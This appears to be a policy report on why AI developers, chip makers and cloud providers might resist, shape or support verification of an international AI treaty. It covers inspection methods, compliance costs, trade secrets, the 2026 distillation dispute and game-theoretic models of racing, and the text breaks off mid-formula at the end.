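# AI developers' and cloud providers' incentives to resist or shape treaty verification

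## What would treaty verification ask of AI companies?

Treaty verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. In nuclear arms control, the parties are governments, and most of what they check, such as missiles and warheads, also belongs to governments. In AI, private companies train the strongest models, design the chips used for training and run most of the data centers that house those chips. Inspectors checking an agreement to cap the size of training runs, or to pause them, would therefore mainly visit private premises. No AI treaty with verification provisions appears to be in force. Researchers have proposed verification measures, many of them modelled on nuclear and chemical inspection.

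Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. Cloud providers rent out computing in their data centers, and the largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Both depend on the firms that design and manufacture chips. All of these companies deal in compute, which means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models and the processing those chips do. The categories overlap. Google, for example, trains models, rents out computing and designs its own chips, so inspectors would deal with it in several capacities at once.

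### From governments to companies

A treaty binds the states that sign it, so a company has to comply only when its own government writes the treaty's terms into domestic law, as governments did for chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, five of which governments can use without any company's help: satellite images, tips from insiders, electricity data, customs records and financial records. These give a government a fair chance of finding a large data center, but they reveal much less about what its hardware is doing. Even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns almost nothing about its computations without special tools, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) points out. The other five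 methods usually need a company to let inspectors in or modify chips.

AI companies' influence over their own inspection would depend on who is building AI when the treaty takes effect. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume that future major projects will involve the state and that the main threat comes from governments trying to cheat. The labs would then have less say over how they are inspected, though the chips would still come from private firms.

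### A short supply chain

Verification looks feasible at all largely because so few firms make and hold AI chips. Tim Fist, of the think tank Institute for Progress, gave rough figures in an August 2026 podcast episode, the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. He said Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of those, and large US cloud providers use around 70% of them. On these numbers, about four in five AI chips are Nvidia designs made by TSMC. Nvidia's share depends on whether the count includes chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers, and may differ when measured by processing power instead of units.

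Inspectors have less to do when a few companies dominate chip supply, but those companies also gain bargaining power. A change to Nvidia's designs would reach most of the world's supply, and negotiators would have no ready substitute if Nvidia refused to make it. China is trying to leave this supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, while they build chips of their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent thought they were "many years behind", but each advance they make would mean more chips that inspectors could count only with access to Chinese factories.

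### What a company would have to show

Verification would start with companies declaring the type, number and identifiers of their AI chips, and which data center holds them. Cloud providers would do most of this reporting because they hold most of the chips, though a lab with its own data center would also file. Inspectors could check the declarations against chip firms' production and sales records. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, since developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. For the same reason, a treaty could not safely exempt small operators, because several sites of around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run. The weak spot is hardware already sold, since nobody has a full record of where it went.

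On-site inspections would test the declarations. In a data center, Wasil and colleagues would have inspectors match chip identifiers to the declared inventory, confirm that total computing power stays under the agreed limit, read the chips' activity logs and look for signs of tampering. In a chip factory, inspectors would estimate output from floor space and the number of lithography machines (the equipment that prints circuits), and check sample chips from the production line for any required safeguards. At a lab, they would review code and training records and check whether the developer ran the safety tests it had promised. Inspections could be periodic, continuous, or at short notice after a suspected violation.

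There is an obvious way to evade each of these. An operator can hide hardware or falsify logs, and a developer can move the forbidden work into an organisation that never registered as an AI developer. Janet Egan, of the think tank Center for a New American Security, recalled in the Center for Humane Technology conversation that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) missed Iraq's secret weapons programme before 1991 because it inspected only declared sites. The agency later gained stronger powers to look elsewhere. The equivalent for AI companies would be inspectors with a right to visit undeclared premises, including those of firms that do not regard themselves as AI firms.

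Fist estimated that about 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips are where they should be. By Fist's count, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 a year. The estimate rests on random sampling. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they notice at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If each inspection checks one chip, 10,000 inspections reach 90% only once about 4,600 chips are missing, which is close to the size of the small sites that worry Scher and Thiergart. Checking a whole hall of machines on each visit would raise or lower that threshold, depending on how a cheat spreads the missing chips around. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the effort would be of a similar order of magnitude to the IAEA's, but weaker evidence that it would catch a careful diversion.

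Location verification could replace many of those visits. It checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, for example by timing the chip's reply to a signal. The chip designer has to build the feature in, and the owner has to leave it switched on. Fist said that Nvidia had already implemented the technique and that several companies were starting to sell it as a service. Anyone who extracts the secret key inside a chip can fake its position, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against this before a treaty could rely on them.

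Verifying what a chip computed is much more intrusive for companies than verifying where it is. One tool is attestation, in which hardware produces a signed statement about which chip or software is running. Recent chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel contain a sealed area that can take a digital fingerprint of a program and sign it. A company can keep its activity log private and hand over only the fingerprint. If inspectors later demand the log, they can check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone has altered it. Egan stressed that today's chips only let a willing user prove that a particular program ran on them. A treaty also needs proof that no forbidden program ran anywhere.

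Under Scher and Thiergart's approach, a data center keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors confirm as many entries as they can, and the operator then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. That makes 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 allow at most about 7 × 10²³ operations. With a treaty ceiling of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2024, inspectors could rule out a violation by that site alone. However, fourteen such sites could exceed the ceiling by pooling their unexplained hours.

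To confirm an entry, a verifier might rerun part of the job in a data center that both sides trust, which would require access to code, data and possibly model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A lab would regard most of this material as trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that competition gives firms good reason to withhold such material and that states have their own secrets to guard. Arms control partly addresses this problem through managed access, a set of inspection rules that let a site shield sensitive items while still showing that it complies. For AI, this might mean giving verifiers enough access to rule out an unauthorised training run without letting them see exactly what the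 chips were working on.

Cloud providers can see how much power a cluster draws and how busy its chips are without opening a customer's files, and early research suggests that these signals can distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work if someone tried hard to disguise the workload. A cruder physical limit may work better. The provider would divide its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and outside connections too slow for large-scale training. It would have to rewire its data center and let inspectors monitor the cables, but nobody would need to read any code.

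Confidential computing, which runs programs in a sealed part of the hardware, is already on sale. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used technology of this kind to let organizations run agreed code on each other's private data without seeing it. Harack thinks such methods are good enough for commercial models but would not trust them to withstand a serious attempt by the United States or China to break in. Egan estimated that tamper-proof devices for data centers were well over a year away. New chip features take longer, because Fist estimates that a design has to be final a year before manufacture begins and that another year passes before the new chips make up most of the world's compute. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on people to do the checking, so companies would have to let them in.

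Staff interviews need no new technology. Inspectors would question researchers, engineers and security staff about what the company is building and whether anything worries them. The main target is labs, where a handful of employees may know about a training run that appears in none of the documents the company hands over. The method would also work at chip factories. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for a wide range of claims. Wasil and colleagues suggest holding interviews regularly, because an employer trying to hide something might stop employees from contacting inspectors on their own. The company would have to make staff available and let them speak freely, but it could still limit knowledge of a hidden project to very few people.

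### Companies in a negotiation between states

Companies do not sign treaties, but governments can hardly negotiate this one without them because they hold much of the relevant knowledge. Fist estimated that fewer than 50 people were working on the engineering of AI verification and expected industry to do most of the remaining work. Negotiators who want to know what a chip can prove, or what an inspection would cost, will end up asking the firms they mean to inspect. Technical advice can delay a treaty even if it turns out to be wrong. Egan told the Center for Humane Technology that, in the debate over a nuclear test ban, a physicist at the research organisation RAND and others argued that seismic stations could not reliably tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and that the doubt slowed progress for years. The stations have since detected all six North Korean tests. Egan did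 not trace that doubt to any commercial interest, but an AI company that gave similar advice would have a commercial interest at stake.

AI companies also lobby their own governments. In the United States, they could lobby the Senate, where a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, and Congress as a whole, which would probably have to pass a separate law before foreign inspectors could enter private premises. No AI treaty has come that far, so the evidence on how AI companies behave comes from domestic bills, export controls and voluntary commitments, and is an imperfect guide to how they would respond to a treaty. Unlike a domestic rule, a treaty would also burden a company's foreign rivals, which is what regulated companies generally want, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A company might therefore accept a measure in a treaty that it would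 fight at home, or do the reverse if the inspectors included nationals of a rival power.

Companies also own the data centers and control the gates, logs and staff schedules, so a government that has promised access must either win their cooperation or compel it. A US cloud provider may run a data center in another country and rent it to customers from a third, so a treaty would have to say which government declares the chips and which one lets the inspectors in.

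### What exists in December 2026

During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the US and Chinese leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described a first session in September, held as part of the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

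A hotline falls well short of verification because the sender decides what to report and nobody checks it. It also depends on companies, since a government can warn of an accident inside a private lab only if it has heard about it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

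Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026), and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that one of these was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. None of the reported commitments requires companies to declare chips or admit inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

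## What could companies lose by being verified?

Verification would burden AI companies even if the agreement behind it limited nothing. Inspections take up staff time and computing time, and inspectors would see some information that is valuable to competitors. Limits on AI development cause a separate loss, since a company barred from training a larger model loses whatever that model would have earned. Companies have a reason not to distinguish between these losses, because a warning about stolen secrets is likely to win more sympathy than a complaint about lost growth.

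Companies would lose the most from limits under proposals for a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five, so nobody could legally train either under the ban, even if inspectors kept companies' secrets safe. The proposal also restricts research, and Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

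In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a much milder agreement, under which the United States and China could still carry out large training runs but would declare them in advance and let monitors watch them. Almost everything companies could lose under that agreement would come from inspection.

### A test for objections

Negotiators can find out whether a company objects to inspection or to the limit itself by offering a less revealing method of checking. If the company drops its objection, it was worried about inspection, but if it objects just as strongly, it probably dislikes the limit.

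A lab might refuse to show its training code to foreign inspectors. Scher describes an alternative in which an AI system, rather than an inspector, reads the code and reports only whether it breaks the rules. A lab that wants to protect its methods should find this much easier to accept. It could fairly object that the system might be fooled or might leak, but it should then be able to name the safeguards that would satisfy it.

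The test can mislead in both directions. A company may have good reason to reject the alternative, because many of the less revealing methods rely on hardware that attackers can break. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect current versions of confidential computing to be hackable, and they cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technology. Negotiators could then offer a method that doesn't rely on such hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, describes how an operator could give evidence that no undeclared work ran on a cluster, without needing a chip that both sides trust. A company may also accept a less revealing method because that method is easier to cheat, so its agreement doesn't prove that the method works.

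Some inspection costs have nothing to do with secrecy. If a company complains about lost computing time, the equivalent offer is a quicker check.

### Leaks and new ways in

A company has to show inspectors more to give them more confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks querying a model through its ordinary interface and otherwise rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the third, they can examine the inside of every model and the training data. The fourth, called "treaty-grade", is meant to catch deliberate deception, and it lets several audit teams inspect the weights and visit sites at short notice. Nobody can carry out the top two levels yet.

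Stolen weights would be the worst loss, but training methods can leak too, and more gradually. Daley points out that even summary reports could, over time, reveal how often a lab runs experiments, especially if an analyst combines them with data on power use, hiring and publications. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so a lab has to guess what its disclosures will reveal in the future as well as now.

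Attackers can exploit verification equipment. Baker and colleagues describe devices that intercept data passing between chips, which an intruder could use to copy a customer's data, and chips that refuse to run forbidden work, which an intruder could use to shut down a data center. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Cloud providers would house and have to secure most of this equipment, but the labs renting the machines would lose their model weights if security failed.

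### The 2026 distillation dispute

Labs have recent reason to think that rivals want to copy them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, and said that when it released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

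The evidence for who was behind the accounts came mainly from Anthropic's own records, with some corroboration from other companies. Anthropic also used the episode to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported. The US government later made similar accusations. In July the White House accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). On September 8 three US security agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that Moonshot had drawn on 18 American models (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) adds evidence from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, government documents and other records, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the outputs of American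 models.

China's commerce ministry first replied in July, saying that the charges lacked "any actual evidence" and that some Chinese models already led the world (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research center). In September the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). It also said that American companies train on Chinese models.

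Part of that reply is right. Anthropic itself describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, and the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for a model it released in July, according to Fortune (2026). But Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and forbids this use of it. The serious allegation is that the Chinese firms used fake accounts to evade those rules, and neither reply addresses it.

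All of this copying went through products on public sale, so it required no inspector. The dispute makes the labs' fear of copying credible, but it does not show that inspections would make copying much easier. That would depend on what information inspectors left with. A developer could learn a great deal from another lab's weights or training code, but a list of chip serial numbers would not help it train a model.

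There are few estimates of what the copied material is worth. Anthropic said that distillation gives a competitor powerful capabilities in "a fraction of the time" and at a fraction of the cost of developing them, but gave no dollar figure. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the gains may not last as labs get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

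### Fees, idle chips and lost customers

Deeper audits cost more. Brundage and colleagues expect higher-level audits to take more of both the company's and the auditors' time. The cost would be a greater burden for smaller developers. Fortune put Moonshot's recurring revenue at over $200 million a year, so audits costing a hypothetical $5 million a year would take up to 2.5% of it.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are a poor guide to what a treaty would cost companies. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites earlier studies that put compliance costs as high as €400,000 for some types of system, and at up to 17% of a system's total cost. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) cites €7,500 and up to two and a half days for assessing a single system. If €7,500 were 17% of a project's cost, the project would cost about €44,000. Frontier training runs cost thousands of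 times more than that, and the work of inspecting them would not grow in proportion.

Who would pay for verification is also unsettled. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends charging AI companies fees, on the grounds that they profit from the risk and know most about it. The fees would go into a ring-fenced fund, and the companies would have no say over who evaluates them. For an international inspectorate, governments would also have to agree on the fees or pay from their own budgets.

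Companies could also lose money if verification interrupted their computing. Baker and colleagues include temporary shutdowns among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, a cloud provider would lose $720,000 in income if 10,000 chips stopped for a day, and a lab in the middle of a training run would lose time. In the worst case, flaws in the chips' security features could force owners to replace millions of chips, because firms usually cannot repair hardware flaws after manufacture.

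Cloud providers might also lose customers who do not want outsiders to see their work. Some customers already hide their work from the cloud provider, which is the main use of confidential computing today. It is hard to say how many would leave, because research on verification has concentrated on engineering. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of the available methods, explicitly leaves out legal and commercial obstacles. The number would depend largely on how many countries joined the treaty. If every large provider faced the same inspections, a customer could avoid them only by buying its own machines or moving to a country outside the treaty, and a well-designed treaty would try to prevent both.

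Chip makers could lose sales for the same reason. A foreign buyer may suspect that a chip with monitoring features lets another government see into its data center, which is one reason Nvidia fears that location checks would reduce its sales. The risk is greatest when a rival offers an unmonitored chip. If a treaty instead caps how many chips a country may buy, the cap itself causes the lost sales, and better privacy protection would not bring them back.

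### Embarrassing discoveries

An inspector looking for one violation may find another. At the second level of audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, auditors would see samples of the training data and records of past incidents. They could discover that a company had neglected its own safety rules or reported only its most favorable test results, which would interest investors, regulators and customers.

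US labs already face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organizations over the material they trained on. If courts could obtain inspectors' notes, a company that complied with the treaty might help its opponents in those lawsuits. The Chinese developers have a similar problem, because their training records could help show whether the distillation accusations against them are true.

A less revealing verification method would remove much of this risk. Inspectors who only add up chip-hours do not need to see training data. If other inspections require access to it, a treaty could bar inspectors from passing on anything unrelated to compliance. That would make companies more willing to cooperate, but it would also keep useful evidence from people with legitimate claims against those companies.

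### Losing a lead

The leading company or country has the most to lose from a limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes about 11% of the remaining gap by absorbing what the leader has already worked out. At the start, this absorption accounts for 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops alone, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to absorb as the gap narrows. Gan took the six-month and 12-month figures from a scenario and fitted the others to them, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not measure any real company's lead.

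If both sides pause, the gap stays the same but protects the leader less over time. Gan assumes computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years a follower that secretly resumed work could close the gap in 5.74 months. This loss comes from the limit itself, so more discreet inspections would not prevent it.

Inspections could still reduce a lead in other ways. If the leader's methods leaked, the follower could learn more from them. Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not the harm from lost secrecy, so it does not estimate this effect. Declaring a training run in advance would also alert competitors to it. Daley concludes that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little incentive to accept even an agreement that requires only warning.

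### How exposure differs between companies

| Company | Main costs of inspection | Main costs of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Leaked weights and methods, legal exposure | Cancelled training runs, a less valuable lead |
| Chipmaker | Disclosed designs, distrustful foreign buyers | Fewer chips sold |
| Cloud provider | Idle chips, extra security work, departing customers | Less demand for large clusters |
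| Open-weight developer | Leaked methods, data sources and unreleased models | Restrictions on publishing weights |
| Chinese developer | Evidence for distillation charges, exposure of technology that Beijing wants to protect | Less chance to catch up |

Chipmakers also have valuable secrets, though not the labs' weights. For the United States and China to trust the same chip, its designer might have to disclose much of the design so that both could check it for backdoors.

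A developer has little to fear from the theft of weights it has already published, but it still has reason to protect its training methods, its data and its next model. A limit could hurt an open developer more than a closed lab, because nobody can recall published weights. Scher's list of possible measures includes preventing the spread of models that can do AI research. A ban on publishing such models would end the open developer's way of doing business, while a closed lab might still be able to sell access to its own.

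How far the state directs Chinese companies matters, and the evidence is mixed. Moonshot has raised billions of dollars from investors, including Alibaba, and its models have American users such as DoorDash and the coding company Cursor. According to CyberScoop, the US security agencies that accused Moonshot of distillation concluded that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. The commerce ministry's threats of countermeasures show that the state protects these companies, not that it runs them. Beijing also appears to think they have secrets worth keeping. In July, the Financial Times reported that Beijing was consulting companies on how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies, according to a reading list in Hoover Institution's *AI's Wider Availability Is Good for China*.

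Moonshot and the Chinese government could want different things from a treaty. Moonshot would suffer directly if an inspection led to sanctions and the loss of American customers. The government might accept that loss in return for a limit on American labs, or refuse inspections that Moonshot would have tolerated.

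## What could companies gain from verification?

A company may want inspections even if it expects them to take up time and expose its secrets. Inspectors could assure it that competitors are also observing the treaty's limits, and a working treaty might make stricter domestic laws less likely. Verification might also burden rivals more than the company itself, create demand for its products, open more countries to its exports and make the public more likely to believe its safety claims. A company could get some of these benefits even if inspectors never caught a violation, so its support for a verification scheme is weak evidence that the scheme works.

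### A race that no lab will leave alone

Any lab that slows down alone risks losing customers and influence to the labs that carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares this situation to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. Gan gives example payoffs for such a game between two governments, which the table applies to two labs. The units are arbitrary, and Lab A's payoff comes first.

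| | Lab B holds back | Lab B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **Lab A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

If Lab B holds back, Lab A gets 2.5 by also holding back and 3.2 by advancing. If Lab B advances, Lab A gets 0.6 by holding back and 1.0 by advancing. Lab A does better by advancing in both cases. Lab B faces the same choice, so both advance and get 1.0, though both would prefer the 2.5 they would get from both holding back.

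In Gan's example, 0.9 of that 1.5 difference comes from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money saved on development. Investors who dismiss the danger might still care about the savings. The blog Continuations argues that a negotiated pause would leave every lab better off, because revenue could catch up with capability while infrastructure spending eased. That seems too optimistic for a lab with few customers, which may be counting on its next model to win some.

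Unlike promises to hold back, inspections can change the payoffs. If inspectors discover Lab A's secret training run in time for Lab B to resume its own work, Lab A gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *p* is the chance of this happening, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* on average, while holding back is worth 2.5. Holding back is at least as good once *p* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%, so inspectors can make it the better choice without catching most cheats.

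### Catching a cheat in time

A discovery helps only if the other lab can still respond. Gan calls the time available to respond the response window. If monitoring uncovers a secret project at an average rate of *m* findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With a 12-month window, a 32% chance requires about 0.032 findings a month, or an average wait of 31 months. With a six-month window, the same chance requires twice that rate.

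An agreement would need faster inspections to hold between near-equal labs than between a clear leader and a distant follower, because a close competitor can catch up sooner. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but would need only 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader. Deterring the better-equipped follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

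Monitoring also has to cost less than the parties gain from it. In Gan's example, neither side will pay for more than about 0.056 findings a month, so they cannot reach a deal if the window is shorter than 6.9 months. Lab B must also be willing to resume work when it learns that Lab A has cheated, which it is in this example because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. Even when all these conditions are met, the labs may still race, because each will cheat if it expects the other to. Verification makes mutual restraint stable once both labs expect it, but negotiators still have to create that expectation.

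The public may need more monitoring than the labs do. With a 32% chance of detection, a lab that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either side in the example would pay for. A lab that considers only its own payoff could therefore sincerely support inspections that are too weak to protect everyone else.

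### How dangerous the labs think the race is

Gan's payoffs assume that both players prefer mutual restraint to a race, but companies may not. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when companies would. In their model, two profit-seeking firms choose how fast to improve their AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, below the firms' maximum speed of 1. If the more advanced AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

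The outcome depends on *h*, a single figure for the disaster risk that firms run by racing. If *h* is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms earn more from racing than from a safe pace, and even full transparency will not stop them. If *h* is above (1 − *g*)α, racing threatens their profits so much that they can keep to a safe pace however late they learn of each other's progress. Between the two, they might race or hold back together. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.0.

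Verification makes the most difference in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. If firms release models six months after developing them and *g* is 0.5, a cheating firm can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. The firms can keep to a safe pace only if this delay is short enough. They could therefore profit from committing to reveal their progress earlier, for example to an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to the company). Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as the evaluator.

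A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern. Two developers each choose to work always safely or always unsafely, and an unsafe developer may lose everything. Both work unsafely if the chance of that loss is below about 52%, and safely if it is above about 92%. Between those thresholds, either outcome is stable.

So a lab that thinks the danger is small has little reason to value verification, because it would rather race than see everyone slow down. It may oppose verification because it disagrees about the risk, rather than because it plans to cheat. Both games count only what the developers could lose. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to others.

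### Raising rivals' costs

A company might also support verification because it would hurt competitors. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm cuts its prices to drive competitors out. Predatory pricing loses money at first and is profitable only if the competitors leave. A firm that raises its competitors' costs can profit immediately, because they produce less and it can then charge more or take their customers. The paper lists regulation as one way to raise those costs, and notes that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

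Raising competitors' costs is profitable for a dominant firm if, at its existing output, the market price rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a rule adds $2 to small competitors' cost of producing each extra unit, which raises the price by $1.20. If the dominant firm's average cost rises by $0.30, it earns $0.90 more per unit. The price rises further when customers have few alternatives. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman add that the small competitors can sometimes profit too, and the rule then works more like a cartel than an attack on them.

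Much of the cost of verification would be fixed, however much a company sold. A lab would need secure rooms for inspectors, and staff to answer their questions, whether it had a thousand customers or a million. If this cost $50 million a year, it would be 0.1% of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion, 10% for one that takes in $500 million, and nearly a quarter for Moonshot.

A fixed cost does not make each extra unit more expensive, so it gives a small lab no direct reason to cut output or raise prices. A large lab benefits from such a cost only if smaller labs close or never start. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that imposing such costs on rivals can be profitable even when the large firm's own costs rise by as much.

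A rule that raises every firm's fixed costs can increase the profits of the firms that stay in the market. In a standard model where identical firms choose how much to produce, each firm's profit before fixed costs is proportional to 1/(*n* + 1)², where *n* is the number of firms. Suppose, hypothetically, that three firms each earn $625 million before fixed costs of $600 million, which leaves each with $25 million. If a new rule adds $50 million to each firm's fixed costs, each firm would lose $25 million, so one leaves. The other two then earn about $1,111 million each and keep $461 million after fixed costs.

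Frontier labs do not fit this example well because they already spend billions of dollars on compute, and another $50 million would rarely put one out of business. The cost would matter more to start-ups and university groups, if the treaty covered them.

### Exempting small developers

Exempting small companies can remove or even reverse the large lab's advantage. If companies with revenue below $1 billion pay nothing, the $500 million company saves its $50 million while the $50 billion company still pays. However, a company whose revenue reaches $1 billion would suddenly owe 5% of it, which gives companies a reason to stay small or split in two. If the exemption covered inspections as well as costs, developers could also split a forbidden training run among exempt companies.

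A better approach is to lower the cost for small developers but still inspect them. If every company paid 0.1% of its revenue, the large lab would pay $50 million, as before, and the small one $500,000. Governments or a common fund could cover the rest of the small lab's costs. A large lab that wants verification because it fears a race should not object, since the treaty would bind its rivals just as firmly. If it insists that everyone pay the same amount, it may care more about burdening its rivals than about preventing a race.

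### Avoiding harsher rules and winning trust

Companies may accept inspections to avoid more damaging measures. The Institute for Progress warned in a 2026 report that a political backlash against AI could lead to poorly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centers. Suppose a lab thinks a ban would cost it $5 billion and a credible treaty would reduce the chance of one by three percentage points. The treaty would then be worth $150 million to the lab for this reason alone.

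Every lab would share that benefit, including those that did nothing to bring about the treaty, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A weak verification scheme could also be as useful to the labs as a strong one, provided it satisfied the politicians.

Verification could also improve a company's reputation. Any lab can announce that its models are safe, so customers learn little from the announcement. A careless lab would find it harder to get an independent inspector to agree. IFP argues that policymakers need more than open letters and companies' private studies to judge the risks of automated AI research. Labs with good evidence should be more willing to accept outside checks than labs with poor evidence, which would prefer that the public had to rely on companies' own statements.

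### Selling the means of compliance

If a treaty requires proof of compliance, companies can sell the tools and services that provide it, and the method chosen determines which companies benefit. Under the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law on tracking exported chips, companies could show where the chips are through facility inspections, their own attestations or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspections would bring work to auditors, while location signals would bring it to chip designers and software firms.

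IFP proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology. The consortium would run prize competitions, set up shared test hardware and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data center. Members would probably learn what inspectors were likely to require before their competitors did, and could have products ready. They could also steer the requirements towards those products.

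### Adding up gains and losses

One rule brings these gains together with the losses described earlier. A company favors a verification scheme when

*qR* + *E* + *P* + *M* > λ*S* + *C* + *L*

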